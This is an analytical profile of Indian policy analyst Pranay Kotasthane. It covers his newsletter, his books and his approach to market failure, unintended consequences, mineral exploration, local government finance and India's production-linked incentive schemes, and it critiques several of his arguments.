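# Pranay Kotasthane on public policy, unintended consequences and technology

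## Kotasthane, his newsletter and his books

Pranay Kotasthane is an Indian public policy analyst who writes on technology, public finance and how the Indian government works. He is deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, and chairs its High Tech Geopolitics Programme. He and a co-author who signs as RSJ write *Anticipating the Unintended*, a free newsletter on public policy. They also wrote *Missing in Action* (2023), an introduction to the subject for Indian readers who have never studied it.

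ISB's *Nitin Pai*, the business school's profile of Takshashila's co-founder, describes Takshashila as an "independent centre for research and education in public policy". Kotasthane first came to the institution as a student on one of its courses, a 12-week graduate certificate.

Before that he designed integrated circuits for mobile processors at two Fortune 500 companies, according to his official profile, the Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane*. Lawfare identified the companies as Texas Instruments and Qualcomm. He described his move into policy in *Pranay Kotasthane Talks Public Policy*, a 2021 episode of Amit Varma's long interview podcast, The Seen and the Unseen. He had failed the entrance examination for India's civil services. Then, around 2012, an intern he played cricket with told him that public policy was something one could study. He took the Takshashila course while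 still employed, left his job in 2013 to try policy work for a year, and stayed in the field.

Kotasthane's engineering background shows in his view that public policy relates to economics roughly as engineering relates to physics. He sees it as an applied trade whose practitioners have to settle on something workable with too little data and too little time. Varma raised the danger that an engineer will treat a country like a circuit. Kotasthane acknowledged the danger and added that even circuits leak current in ways their designers never planned.

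The programme he now chairs studies how technology and relations between states affect each other, with semiconductors, telecoms and space among its main subjects. Its newsletter and podcast, Kotasthane's *Technopolitik*, is written "from an Indian national interest perspective"; edition 49 covered a round of US-India technology and defence deals and worries about TikTok. The programme's people also work on artificial intelligence. CASI's *Bharath Reddy*, a short profile of one of its researchers, credits Takshashila's discussion document on AI governance to Reddy, Pai and three others. Kotasthane is not among them, so the document reflects his institution's thinking but is only indirect evidence of his own.

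His own list of publications includes work well outside technology, such as models of how a conflict between India and Pakistan might escalate, studies of public health spending, a chapter on defence finance and a piece on a Bengaluru metro line. He has written columns and book reviews for the newspaper *Business Standard* since at least 2014. The early ones in its archive, *Pranay Kotasthane*, are mostly about foreign affairs, including Afghanistan, West Asia and how Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons.

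### *Anticipating the Unintended*

The newsletter began on 29 October 2019. It ran to 78 editions in its first year, according to The Leap Journal's *Anticipating the Unintended, an India-focused public policy newsletter completes one year* (2020). At that point it came out twice a week, with a long essay mid-week and four short ones at the weekend. The short essays had fixed headings: PolicyWTF, on an especially bad policy; India Policy Watch, on a current Indian problem; A Framework a Week, on a tool for thinking; and Matsyanyaaya, on foreign policy, after a Sanskrit term for a world in which big fish eat small ones.

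The pace of *Anticipating the Unintended* has since dropped to about one edition a week. The newsletter had reached number 346 by about June 2026, according to its entry in the Reletter directory. Readership has grown slowly. An older TuneIn description of the audio version gave more than 8,000 subscribers, and Kotasthane and RSJ's home page for the newsletter gives over 13,000.

Kotasthane wrote the first twenty editions alone, and RSJ joined at the twenty-first. RSJ is short for Raghu Sanjaylal Jaitley, a pseudonym. He told Varma in The Seen and the Unseen's *Raghu Sanjaylal Jaitley's Father's Scooter* that he had combined the names of two characters the actor Aamir Khan played in films of the early 1990s. Each writer signs his own sections of the newsletter. Anyone quoting it needs to check the signature, because Kotasthane may not share an argument signed by RSJ.

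The title comes from a distinction between unintended and unanticipated consequences that Kotasthane picked up in a lecture by the political scientist Pratap Bhanu Mehta. An unintended consequence is an effect that policymakers did not aim for. It often arises because people change their behaviour in response to the policy, and it may still be foreseeable. Singh and Kotasthane (2017) had already discussed this distinction in a Takshashila paper, *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones*, which takes up an earlier argument that scholars wrongly conflate the two ideas. A government therefore cannot excuse a bad result merely by saying that it did not intend it.

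Think tanks mostly advise people in power, but Kotasthane and RSJ write for citizens. They explain this choice in economic terms, with politicians supplying policies and voters demanding them. If voters learn to demand better policies, politicians should supply them. RSJ connected this to an old American argument between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann thought modern society had become too complicated for its voters. In his view, each voter sees a small part of it and has only a rough picture of the rest, which politicians exploit to win elections, so experts must stand between the public and lawmakers. Dewey admired this analysis but rejected Lippmann's solution. He wanted to improve what the public knows and then draw on its collective judgement. RSJ sides with Dewey, and told Varma that he found the idea of a filtering layer of experts revolting.

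Varma worried about the newsletter's reach, since only a small share of Indians read English well enough to follow it. RSJ replied that readers had written in to say they had passed the civil service examination, and that perhaps a third of each week's new subscribers had university addresses. That is encouraging, but it supports a somewhat different theory from the authors' own, because new civil servants are on the supply side of policy. In a country with more than 900 million registered voters, 13,000 subscribers can do little to change demand directly. If the newsletter changes anything, it probably does so through the officials and students who read it.

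*Puliyabaazi*, the Hindi-Urdu podcast that Kotasthane co-hosts, fits the stated aim better. It covers politics, policy and technology, and RSJ thought in 2021 that it reached many more people than the newsletter. Saurabh Chandra was Kotasthane's co-host at the time, and Khyati Pathak, an artist and former IT consultant, has also hosted it. In one episode, Varma explained the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek in Hindi, which he thought might be a first.

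### Four terms

Kotasthane assumes his readers know a few terms from economics and political science. A *market failure* occurs when voluntary exchange gives a poor result for society, for example because one side lacks information or because the exchange harms people outside it. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves money for itself and its customers but harms the villages downstream.

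The counterpart, *government failure*, is state action that makes things worse or misses its aim because of poor information, bad incentives or weak administration. In *5 beliefs to let go of before learning public policy*, an extract from their book, Kotasthane and Jaitley give the example of Mumbai's ban on alcohol, which began in 1949. The ban was supposed to prevent alcoholism, but it made bootlegging profitable, and smugglers put the profits into other crimes.

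*State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on its staff, money, powers and institutions. A state has too little of it if it promises healthcare to everyone but cannot keep a doctor in a clinic fifty kilometres outside a big city.

*Industrial policy* means state action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, equity stakes, purchase guarantees or protection from imports. For example, by 2022 China, the United States, India, the European Union and Japan had all announced multi-billion-dollar plans for new semiconductor plants.

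### *Missing in Action*

Penguin published *Missing in Action: Why You Should Care About Public Policy* on 23 January 2023, with RSJ credited on the cover as Raghu S. Jaitley. The book is intended for "the proverbial man or woman on the street", as the podcast Grand Tamasha put it when Kotasthane was a guest. Kotasthane and Jaitley present it as an extension of the newsletter and of its hope of working on the demand side. On their page for the book, they write that this can work only if people have the time and mental space to discuss policy and believe that discussion can show them what is good for them. They acknowledge that they assume both.

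The second assumption matters a lot because they have a low opinion of current public debate. ThePrint's *New book aims to make public policy 'interesting', equips readers with tools* reproduced a passage at the launch in which they call much of it "a partisan sniping contest", where people judge a policy by the party, or sometimes the one person, behind it. To give readers something else to judge by, the book opens with a list of beliefs to unlearn, such as the belief that good intentions produce good policies.

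The next three parts cover the citizen's dealings with the state (*Sarkaar*), the market (*Bazaar*) and society (*Samaaj*). The first is about a state that tries to do too much and neglects basic jobs such as schooling and healthcare. The second is about why many Indians distrust markets and why interventions in them so often backfire. The third is about how far a state should try to reform the society it governs, which is still debated in India because the framers of its constitution meant it to change society as well as set up a government. Readers can take the chapters in any order.

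Each chapter tells a story and draws one concept from it. Kotasthane and Jaitley call the book a "pop public policy book" and warn that it contains no formal interviews or field reporting. The stories are mostly Indian, on the grounds that introductions to policy usually give Indian readers foreign examples. They include price caps on heart stents, the history of sandalwood, and *Naya Daur*, a 1957 Hindi film which Kotasthane and Jaitley interpret as opposing Prime Minister Nehru's faith in reform from above. Some examples come from outside India, and one of the better-liked passages explains how prisoners of war came to use cigarettes as money.

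The warm praise in the publisher's material comes from people close to the project. Varma, who wrote that the book would be essential reading in fifty years, is a friend of Kotasthane's and used to edit Takshashila's magazine. Another endorser, the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani, wrote a book built on the same trio of society, state and market. The third endorsement is from Vijay Kelkar, a former finance secretary.

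Reviews were also mostly favourable, although the authors chose the ones they quote. Fahad Hasin, in the *Hindustan Times*, credited them with "simple but powerful frameworks" and treated the book as a companion to *In Service of the Republic*, a weightier work by Kelkar and the economist Ajay Shah. Ashish Kulkarni, who writes an economics blog, taught a class of 13- and 14-year-olds from the book. He said it worked well, and that one pupil called sarcasm the authors' secret superpower.

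More critical comments have come from ordinary readers, although about 85 per cent of the 150 Goodreads ratings for *Missing In Action* are four or five stars. One reader found the book a primer that would disappoint anyone wanting detailed analysis of a particular policy. Another thought the references had a North Indian flavour that did not match the breadth of the material. A third complained that it left out India's policy successes, so that readers learn what to avoid but little about what works. Kelkar, by contrast, had promised "both policy triumphs and disasters" in his endorsement. The complaint is serious if it is right, because successful policies might share features with failed ones, so a collection of failures cannot show which features caused the failure.

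The fullest list of objections is in a blog review, *Missing In Action (Pranay Kotasthane and RSJ)* (2025), whose writer loved the book. He noticed that the list of beliefs to unlearn gave the correct view in one place where it should have given the myth. He also could not tell what "political economy" meant, although the publisher had promised a book without jargon. He took a free-market position on education and healthcare, which Kotasthane and Jaitley count among the state's duties, and did not think that taxes should pay for either. He felt, too, that the chapter on secularism favoured Nehru's version of it over that of his critics. The Goodreads reader who thought the book left out successes also objected to its treatment of Hinduism. Kotasthane and Jaitley say that they tried to keep the book free of dogma, but these two readers were least persuaded on religion.

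### The other books

Kotasthane's first book-length project in this area was *India's Marathon: Reshaping the Post-Pandemic World Order* (Takshashila, 2020), which he edited with Anirudh Kanisetti and Nitin Pai. The anthology collects fifteen essays by different writers, who each make their own arguments about India's choices after COVID-19, on subjects from relations with China and the United States to tax reform.

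Bloomsbury then published *When the Chips Are Down: A Deep Dive into a Global Crisis*, which Kotasthane wrote with Abhiram Manchi. Upadhyaya, in a piece also titled *When the Chips Are Down*, gave the release date as 18 November 2023. The book is 172 pages long, according to Bhattacharjee's review *Geo-economics on the frontline* (2023), and draws directly on Kotasthane's first career. He and Manchi ask why the United States and Taiwan came to dominate semiconductors while Russia and India fell behind, and whether China's chip industry is a threat.

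Penguin published *We, The Citizens*, the most recent of the four books, in February 2024. Kotasthane wrote it with Pathak and the economist Anupam Manur. Like *Missing in Action*, it covers the state, the market and society, but it is a graphic narrative for readers of any age.

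## How he reasons from a problem to a policy

Kotasthane explains his method in pieces, in interviews and in *Missing in Action*. They fit together best if the analyst starts by stating the problem and asking whether markets or society can solve it. If they can't, the analyst identifies the market failure that would justify state action, picks an instrument to suit that failure, checks whether the state can run it, and works out how people will respond. Kotasthane himself links the failure to the instrument, and he expects his students to project outcomes and consider everyone affected before they recommend anything, but the rest of the sequence is inferred.

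The eightfold path, a checklist by the American policy scholar Eugene Bardach, appears in an unsigned Coggle mind map of the Takshashila course on which Kotasthane teaches. The checklist starts with defining the problem and gathering evidence, and ends with making a decision and explaining it. Kotasthane's own explanations rely much more on economics.

### From market failure to instrument

On The Seen and the Unseen, Kotasthane sorted market failures into five kinds. An exchange may harm outsiders (a negative externality) or benefit them (a positive externality). A firm may have so much market power that its customers can't go elsewhere. One side of an exchange may know much more than the other (information asymmetry). The fifth kind involves public goods, such as national defence, which benefit people whether or not they pay, so private firms have little reason to supply them.

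He takes three possible responses from Kelkar and Shah's *In Service of the Republic*: the state can produce something, finance it or regulate it. Production may make sense for a public good and finance for a positive externality, while the other three failures call for regulation. In the middle of the pandemic, he gave the example of vaccines, which he classed as private goods with a positive externality because one person's dose also protects others. On that diagnosis, the government should pay for the doses but does not need to learn how to manufacture them. Many people had assumed that vaccines were a public good and that the government should therefore make them.

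He is less precise about society. His essay "A Case for Societism" argues, in Varma's summary, that people think too much about the state and markets when society could solve many problems. But Kotasthane gave Varma no test like the five market failures for when society can solve a problem, so this step is mostly a reminder to consider whether it can.

Takshashila also teaches a longer list of eight instruments. *8 things the Government can do about FOSS* (Poruri, 2022), written after a weekend class, describes the list and applies it to free and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Santhosh Notes' *Fundamentals of Public Policy* has the same eight, with the last two swapped. Neither writer credits the list to Kotasthane, so it is safest to attribute it to his institution. Its name, "8 things governments do", is similar to the title of an appendix in Bardach's handbook.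 Most of the examples here are Poruri's.

| Instrument | Applied to open-source software |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Let each office choose its own software |
| Engage in rhetoric | Praise open-source projects in public |
| Nudge | Show buyers the open-source products first |
| Umpire | Enforce existing rules, such as licence terms |
| Change incentives marginally | Pay offices to test a switch |
| Change incentives drastically | Ban closed-source software |
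| Change ownership | Nationalise a software company and open its code |
| Do it yourself | Have government programmers write the software |

The list runs roughly from the mildest action to the most intrusive. Poruri first thought an advertising campaign was a nudge, but a teacher told him that advertising is rhetoric. In this scheme, a nudge changes how people see a choice without changing what they gain or lose by it.

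Kotasthane sets a high bar for government spending, whatever the policy instrument. Following Kelkar and Shah, he reckons that each rupee the government spends costs society about three, because raising the money causes losses elsewhere in the economy. A project costing ₹5,000 crore (a crore is ten million) should therefore bring benefits of more than ₹15,000 crore. That ratio is much higher than the one used in the US, where the government's budget office for many years told agencies to add only 25 cents to each dollar. India's tax system may well be more wasteful than America's, but many schemes would be worthwhile at a ratio of 1.25 and not at three, and Kotasthane did not defend the higher figure in the interview.

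### Judging by results

Kotasthane and Jaitley ask readers to drop five beliefs, two of which are about how to judge a policy. The first is that a policy should be judged by its intentions. They object partly because nearly every policy has a worthy stated aim, so the aims don't help a citizen tell a good policy from a bad one. The second is that India has good policies which officials implement badly. They reply that a plan that ignores implementation was never good, since a government has the expertise to foresee at least some of the trouble. The other three beliefs are about stubbornness. People overvalue what they already know, admire analysts who never change their minds, and think economics means choosing between capitalism and socialism.

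Kotasthane had a longer list of eight such beliefs when he spoke to Varma in 2021. It included the ideas that politics is disgusting, that experience of one village can settle a national question, and that a policy is justified if it does some good. He said of the last that everything does some good, and that even the COVID lockdown gave people in Uttar Pradesh a view of the Shivalik hills.

He applies the rule about implementation to reforms he likes. Varma admired the economics of India's 2020 farm laws, which loosened controls on the sale of crops, and blamed the government for mishandling the politics. Kotasthane agreed that the laws looked great on paper but would not separate the economics from the politics. He argued that the state had paid farmers to grow a certain crop for 30 or 40 years, so their fear of losing that support was predictable, and a plan that did not reassure them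 was a bad plan. The government repealed the laws in 2021.

Varma had a deeper objection to judging policies by their results. He argued that society is too complicated for anyone to add up all the effects of a policy, and that some things are wrong whatever their results. He would have opposed demonetisation, the overnight cancellation of most of India's banknotes in 2016, even if it had worked. Kotasthane replied that a proper count includes who bears the burdens, and that he dislikes burdening many people to benefit a few. This addresses unfairness, but it doesn't really answer Varma's point about rights.

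His favourite success is the civil service pension reform of 2004. Until then, the state promised its employees a pension whatever the condition of its finances. Under the reform, new recruits and the government both paid into a fund. The reform exempted existing employees, so the unions had little to fight about, and the people who would lose had not yet been hired. Kotasthane said it went so smoothly that hardly anyone had heard of it. But by his own standard of judging policies by their results, he called it a success too early. The employees who lost out organised once there were enough of them. From 2022 several states went back to the old pension, and in 2024 the central government announced a new guaranteed pension for its own staff.

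### Prices as information

Kotasthane's trust in markets draws heavily on Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which he discussed with Agarwal in *Pranay Kotasthane on navigating an uncertain world*. Hayek argues that nobody knows everything needed to decide how an economy should use a resource such as a metal, because the knowledge is scattered among miners, traders and manufacturers. If the metal becomes scarce, its price rises. A phone maker then uses less of it or looks for a substitute, without having to know why it is scarce, and another miner digs more. Kotasthane likes the economist Alex Tabarrok's description of a price as "a signal wrapped in an incentive".

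Indian companies ignored rare earths because prices were low, just as few people who used a cigarette lighter knew, or needed to know, that it contained the rare earth metal cerium. India's rare earth imports came to about $186 million in a year, which Kotasthane says is less than Americans spend on avocados. Prices rose after China restricted its exports, and he expects companies to become interested if the government lets them enter the industry.

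Controlling a price therefore seldom removes the pressure behind it. Kotasthane and Jaitley's example is a cap on cinema ticket prices, which they expect to make popcorn more expensive. But prices can also be misleading, and CORE Econ's economics textbook has a unit on such cases. A polluting factory's prices, for example, leave out the damage it does. Kotasthane's list of market failures covers this problem. He follows Hayek in presuming in favour of markets, and treats the failures on his list as exceptions.

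### Unintended, unanticipated, or both

The modern study of unintended consequences goes back to the American sociologist Robert Merton, who published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" in 1936. Merton gave several explanations for why actions so often have results nobody expected, including ignorance and error. Another was that people sometimes want the immediate result of an action so badly that they don't consider its other effects.

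The case for keeping "unintended" apart from Merton's "unanticipated" comes from the scholar Frank de Zwart, who wanted separate attention for the harms that officials foresee and accept. In 2015 he set out the possibilities in a table, which Singh and Kotasthane then modified to take account of quantities:

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | Planned benefits | Harms foreseen and accepted |
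| Unanticipated | Benefits beyond those planned | Harms larger than foreseen; harms and benefits that nobody foresaw |

De Zwart had left the bottom-left cell empty, reasoning that nobody can intend what they don't expect. Singh and Kotasthane use it for the extra benefit when a policy does more good than its makers planned. They consider the size of effects because it can determine whether a policy is acceptable. For example, a 0.5 per cent rise in emissions may be tolerable where a 75 per cent rise is not. Oddly, their table has no cell for benefits that fall short of the plan, which must be one of the most common disappointments in public policy.

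Kotasthane's account of India's polyester industry is an example of a harm that officials could have foreseen. It appeared in a January 2024 edition of the newsletter, reproduced in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Anticipating the Unintended*. The main input for polyester is a chemical called purified terephthalic acid, or PTA. In October 2013 its two major Indian producers, Reliance and a Mitsubishi company, asked the government for anti-dumping duties, which are extra taxes on imports sold at unfairly low prices. The government agreed. The duties were supposed to last six months but stayed for more than six years, and in 2018 the government added a further tariff.

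Indian polyester clothing became more expensive just as Bangladesh and Vietnam had easier access to rich markets. Women suffered most from the lost business, because 46 per cent of Indian women in manufacturing work in textiles and apparel. Companies that made their own PTA gained, since their rivals had to pay more for it. The government dropped the anti-dumping duties in 2020 but at the same time raised duties on polyester to protect yarn makers.

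Kotasthane took the causal explanation from a 2022 paper by Abhishek Anand and Naveen Joseph Thomas, and he acknowledges that Bangladesh's trade privileges also mattered. He doesn't say how many jobs were lost because of the duties. Still, the mechanism is simple and easy to believe, because taxing an input makes the things produced from it cost more.

Delhi's winter smog has a much longer chain of causes. The state guarantees a price for rice, so farmers grow it in dry Punjab. A 2009 law made them plant later in the summer to save groundwater. They now harvest late and have little time before sowing the next crop, so they all burn their stubble at once. Kotasthane thinks nobody in the 1960s could have imagined this result. Varma replied that people then could at least have known that the guaranteed price would distort the market. Varma was probably right, but such a vague warning would have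 been hard to act on.

### Searching for minerals

Kotasthane's proposal for mineral exploration uses almost every step of the method. The problem is that India depends on imports for lithium, cobalt and nickel, as the government acknowledged to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Higher prices should encourage mining at home, but someone first has to find out how much of a mineral the ground holds and at what concentration. Kotasthane told Agarwal that no miner will commit ten years of money and effort without being close to certain. He calls this problem information asymmetry and accepts public funding for exploration.

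"Information asymmetry" is a doubtful label here, because it means that one side knows something the other doesn't, and before exploration nobody knows. The problem is better described as a positive externality, since an explorer's findings also help other miners who haven't paid for them. In his own scheme, Kotasthane prescribes regulation for information asymmetry and finance for positive externalities, so his conclusion follows only if the problem is a positive externality.

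He also wants to change how India grants the right to explore. In other countries, he says, a company applies for an area and gets approval within days, first come, first served. India holds auctions, which he considers slow and heavily political. His objection is consistent with his admiration for prices, because an auction works by drawing out what bidders know, and they know very little about unexplored ground.

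His usual example is a lithium deposit at Reasi, in Jammu and Kashmir. Shuchismita (2023), in *Lithium among critical, strategic mineral blocks to go under hammer today*, reported that the government was about to auction it in a first batch of twenty blocks, after only preliminary exploration. According to The Himalayan Post's *Reasi Lithium Auction Fails Due to Lack of Bidders*, the sale failed and the mines minister later said there had been no bidders. Greater Kashmir reported that the next stage of exploration was due by January 2026. The block was still unsold when Kotasthane spoke to Agarwal, some time after October 2025.

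Reasi is better evidence for exploring first than against auctions. The Ministry of Mines' *Lithium Reserve in J&K* (2024) estimates the deposit at 5.9 million tonnes of ore, averaging 583 parts of lithium per million. That is about 3,400 tonnes of lithium, less than 2 per cent of what the world mines in a year. Hard-rock lithium mines in other countries typically work ore several times richer. Companies may have stayed away because the deposit looked poor, in which case a different way of allotting it would have made no difference. Proper exploration would at least have shown sooner whether it was poor.

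Indian policy is also more flexible than Kotasthane's description suggests. A 2023 law created a special licence for exploration, and the government offered the first 13 blocks under it in March 2025, according to *India Launches First-Ever Exploration Licence Auction for Critical Minerals* in India's World. These licences are auctioned, but the government reimburses up to half of the holder's exploration spending, as Chambers' *Mining 2025* (2025) explains. Approved private agencies can also get publicly funded exploration projects directly, according to *NPEAs to directly get exploration projects of critical minerals* in Greater Kashmir. So the government already accepts the case for public money, and the disagreement is over when it pays and who can take part.

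Kotasthane's institution, Takshashila, is more cautious than he was with Agarwal. Its page for the *MineralPolitik Project* says the government cancelled nine auctions of critical-mineral blocks after seven rounds of trying to sell them. Takshashila wants the state to pay its share of exploration costs upfront, as the state does for semiconductor plants. It would keep auctions for most blocks, with a single sealed bid to discourage overbidding, and would consider first come, first served allocation only for strategically important ones.

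This caution is reasonable, because in 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled 122 telecom licences that the government had issued first come, first served, after officials moved the cut-off date in a way that favoured some applicants. Two years later it cancelled more than 200 coal allocations made without competitive bidding. India turned to auctions partly because of these scandals, and Indian Infrastructure's *Opening Up* (2026) still describes auctions as the transparent way to allocate minerals. An exploration permit is worth far less than a telecom licence, so there is less to gain from manipulating the order of applications. But Kotasthane didn't ask Agarwal how officials would behave, although he tells others to ask questions of that kind.

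Changing the queue might not attract miners anyway. An industry source quoted in Financial Express' *Rethink auction, fast-track exploration* (2025) blamed high costs and frequent policy changes for keeping big mining companies away.

### "It will backfire"

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that opponents of reform keep using the same three arguments. They say a reform will make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something else of value (jeopardy). *The rhetoric of reaction extended* illustrates these with electric cars. Critics say that making the batteries will increase emissions, that other countries will burn the oil anyway, or that the cost will fall on the poor. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), concluded that evidence sometimes supports such claims but that they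 are often speculation.

A writer whose newsletter is called *Anticipating the Unintended* is open to this charge. Hirschman showed only that the three arguments are easy to make, not that they are false, so each case needs its own evidence. The polyester story has dates, a plausible mechanism and a study behind it. Mumbai's alcohol ban is a weaker case. Kotasthane told Varma that nobody can say how much of the city's underworld was due to prohibition. He also assumed, without giving figures, that people would go on drinking much as before, and one can't judge the ban without knowing whether it reduced drinking.

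Leaving things alone can also do harm. The World Bank's *Effective regulation often requires adaption to unforeseen events* (2023) gives social media as a case where too little regulation had large effects that nobody foresaw. Poruri makes a similar point about software: a government that does nothing pays nothing at first, but it may pay heavily when a security breach comes. Takshashila's list includes doing nothing as an option to compare with the others, but the comparison isn't quite even, because Kotasthane triples the cost of public spending and has no similar rule for losses from delay. The term "government failure" tilts the same way. *What is government failure* points out that people commonly use it for ineffective action, with the implication that less government would be better.

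Kotasthane and Jaitley answer this in general terms on their page for *Missing in Action*, where they profess "strong faith in markets" but say they understand the limits of markets and the critical role of the state and society. Kotasthane's recommendations are better evidence than a statement anyone could make, since he wants the state to pay for vaccines and to spend more, and sooner, on finding minerals. He also uses unintended consequences mostly to attack existing policies, such as import duties and guaranteed crop prices, whereas Hirschman's reactionaries were resisting change. His own reforms can backfire too, and he has been less thorough in examining how.

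## State capacity and industrial policy

Kotasthane is cautious about new government schemes largely because he thinks the Indian state takes on too much and does much of it badly. Rohini Nilekani, in her endorsement of *Missing in Action*, summed up the book's picture of the state as "powerful yet ineffective, well-intentioned yet weak, and ambitious yet underperforming". The Government of India partly agrees. *Building Strategic Resilience and Strategic Indispensability*, a chapter of its Economic Survey, treats state capacity as "the binding constraint" on India today. A *binding constraint* is the obstacle whose removal would most help an activity grow.

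### Who spends the money

Kotasthane traces much of the weakness to how little money reaches local government. In his ThePrint article *India isn't competing with China. It's up against many city governments*, he argues that China's cities deserve the credit for its rise that people give to the leaders in Beijing. Nearly 51 per cent of Chinese government spending happens below the provincial level, while India's city governments account for less than 3 per cent of public spending.

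He takes his explanation of why this helped China from the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang. Under Deng Xiaoping, local officials won promotion by producing growth, and Beijing's orders were broad enough for them to try different methods. Some backed village enterprises and others courted foreign investors. Shanghai now picks its own leading industries, owns the carmaker SAIC and has put money into SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer.

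Indian cities can do little of this. They produce about 60 per cent of India's GDP, but all municipal corporations together raise revenue of their own worth only 0.4 per cent of GDP, according to central bank figures that Kotasthane cites. He told Agarwal that state government grants make up about half of Bengaluru's budget of roughly ₹100 billion, so the city can't plan ahead. He would give local governments a fixed share of the national goods and services tax. Where the rate is 18 per cent, they would get two points, and the centre and the state would get eight each. This is hard to achieve because the constitution leaves cities to the states, which would lose money and power. He likes a remark by the economist Raja Chelliah that everyone wants decentralisation, but only down to their own level.

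The figures hold up, although he is inconsistent about what the Indian one covers. In the interview it covered everything below the state level, but in his article it covered only cities. Janata Weekly's *The Mission Creep Problem in Panchayat Finances* gives 3 per cent for all local government in India, against 51 per cent in China and 27 per cent in the United States. Business Standard put the Indian share at under 4 per cent. Since these figures cover all local government, cities alone must spend even less. Staffing follows a similar pattern. Batson (2025), in *Historical trajectories of local government in India and China*, cites data from the political scientist Devesh Kapur showing that India has many more of its public servants at state level than China has in its provinces, and many fewer in cities and towns.

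But a government's share of spending doesn't show how much say it has over how the money is used. Part of China's 51 per cent goes on pensions and unemployment insurance, which local governments have to provide. And if Ang is right, the money worked because officials were competing for promotion within a single party. An Indian mayor with a bigger budget wouldn't have that incentive. Voters might put pressure on mayors instead, but Kotasthane doesn't show that they would. He does acknowledge the Chinese system's problems, including overcapacity and the 30 per cent of industrial firms that were losing money in mid-2024.

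### Ingredients, not recipes

Kotasthane is wary of copying other countries' industrial policies. He sees an economy as a complex system in which one change causes others that nobody can predict, so a policy that worked in South Korea may fail in a country with different starting conditions. South Korea's home market was small, so its companies had to export, and foreign buyers exposed those that were wasting their subsidies. India's home market is large enough for companies to survive without exporting, which tempts governments to shut out foreign rivals and leaves companies without that discipline.

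He therefore recommends borrowing "ingredients, not recipes", meaning things that almost any manufacturer needs, such as cheap electricity, workable labour rules, low barriers to trade and land that a company can buy. Entrepreneurs then find out which industries suit the place. He thinks India has already fixed one of these problems, the trade barriers between its states. Before the national goods and services tax replaced a patchwork of state taxes in 2017, companies kept a warehouse in every state, and some found it cheaper to send goods from Tamil Nadu to neighbouring Kerala through Colombo, in Sri Lanka.

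Governments are supposed to acquire land for companies only in exceptional cases, but this has become normal for big projects, which Kotasthane takes as proof that the land market is still broken. China got around the problem partly through coercion, which he doesn't recommend. Its other advantage was that it had provided basic schooling for decades before its economy opened in 1978, and building an educated population takes a generation.

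Kotasthane cites non-leather footwear in Tamil Nadu as an example of the approach working. Brands such as Nike hire contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, and several of these have built factories in the state's smaller towns. He credits cheap labour, decent infrastructure and reasonably priced power, and mentions in passing that there was "also a government angle".

The government's role was larger than that. The Tamil Nadu State Planning Commission's *Tamil Nadu Footwear & Leather Products Policy 2022* (2022) set targets of ₹200 billion of investment and more than 200,000 jobs. India Briefing's *How the Tamil Nadu footwear industry is competing with Southeast Asian markets* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturers Feng Tay, Pou Chen and Hong Fu signed agreements with the state government. Leatherbiz's *Special praise for Tamil Nadu in economic survey* (2025) reported that the central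 government gave some of the credit to new industrial zones in rural areas. The state also already accounted for nearly half of India's footwear exports. Officials chose a sector and pursued particular companies, which is close to the sectoral approach that Kotasthane says he doesn't favour. The ingredients may have been necessary, but this case can't show that they were enough without that approach and the state's existing strength in footwear.

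The Lowy Institute agrees that successful industrialisers shared some basic features, though no two had identical institutions. But it attributes the early success of India's state-led steel industry partly to the fact that the bureaucrats in charge knew the industry well. If successful industrialisation also depends on expert officials, India needs a more capable state as well as a less intrusive one.

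### Paying for production

Since 2020, India's main industrial policy, the *Production Linked Incentive* (PLI), has used sector-specific schemes to pay firms according to their sales of goods made in India. Kotasthane calls PLI "a bandaid, not a solution". He thinks it can help an industry in which India already has a *comparative advantage*, meaning that India gives up less of other production to make those goods than other countries would. By his count, only one or two of the 14 or 15 schemes show good results. Constraints on land, labour and power hold back the rest, and subsidies do not remove them. CSIS's *Potted Plants are Pretty but the Jungle Teems with Life* makes the same criticism.

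The official results look much better. By March 2026 the schemes had brought ₹2.4 trillion of investment, more than 1.4 million jobs and ₹15.2 trillion of exports, according to Outlook Business' *PLI schemes led to investments of over ₹2.40 lakh cr* (2026). But three months earlier the government had reported 439,000 jobs and ₹8.3 trillion of exports, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Disburses ₹28,748 Cr Under PLI Scheme till December*. Jobs and exports can't have grown that fast, so the two statements probably count different things, or one of them contains a mistake.

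The rating agency ICRA's *Cross-sectoral trends and outlook* puts investment at ₹2.3 trillion, 55 to 60 per cent of what the government expected. It considers the schemes broadly successful at drawing in private money, although several sectors are behind schedule. Only about a fifth of the incentives had been paid or had fallen due. Since firms earn the incentives by selling more, this suggests that production is well behind plan. It also means that the schemes' shortfalls have cost taxpayers much less than the headline budget.

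Whether "one or two" is fair depends on the measure. Electronics had received ₹156 billion by March 2026, according to Rediff's *PLI Incentives Disbursed*, compared with ₹287 billion for all sectors by the previous December. Measured by payments, Kotasthane is roughly right. But solar panels attracted the most investment and pharmaceuticals the second most, according to Business Today's *PLI scheme attracts Rs 2.4 lakh crore in investments till March 2026* (2026), so his count seems too harsh on both. None of these totals shows what companies would have built without the subsidy. Manufacturing's share of GDP fell from 15.4 per cent in 2020 to 14.3 per cent in 2025, according to Rediff's *Shortcuts Won't Build Industrial Capability* (2025), against the official goal of 25 per cent that Kotasthane cites.

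Agarwal thought that both PLI and the criticism of it left out what he called "political elbow grease". Smartphones are India's great manufacturing success of recent years, and he argued that much of that success came from this kind of work. When the Taiwanese company Foxconn came to India to make iPhones, poor worker hostels and dirty bathrooms nearly held the project back, and someone had to fix these problems locally.

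Kotasthane doubted the causal story. He said Foxconn could build a hostel and had an interest in doing so. If it couldn't get the land, he argued, land was the binding constraint and the government should deal with that. He also thought India's starting point was better than that of Zhengzhou, the Chinese city with Foxconn's biggest plant. When Agarwal pressed him, he accepted that the last mile matters, but wanted officials to spend their effort on things like how labour inspectors behave.

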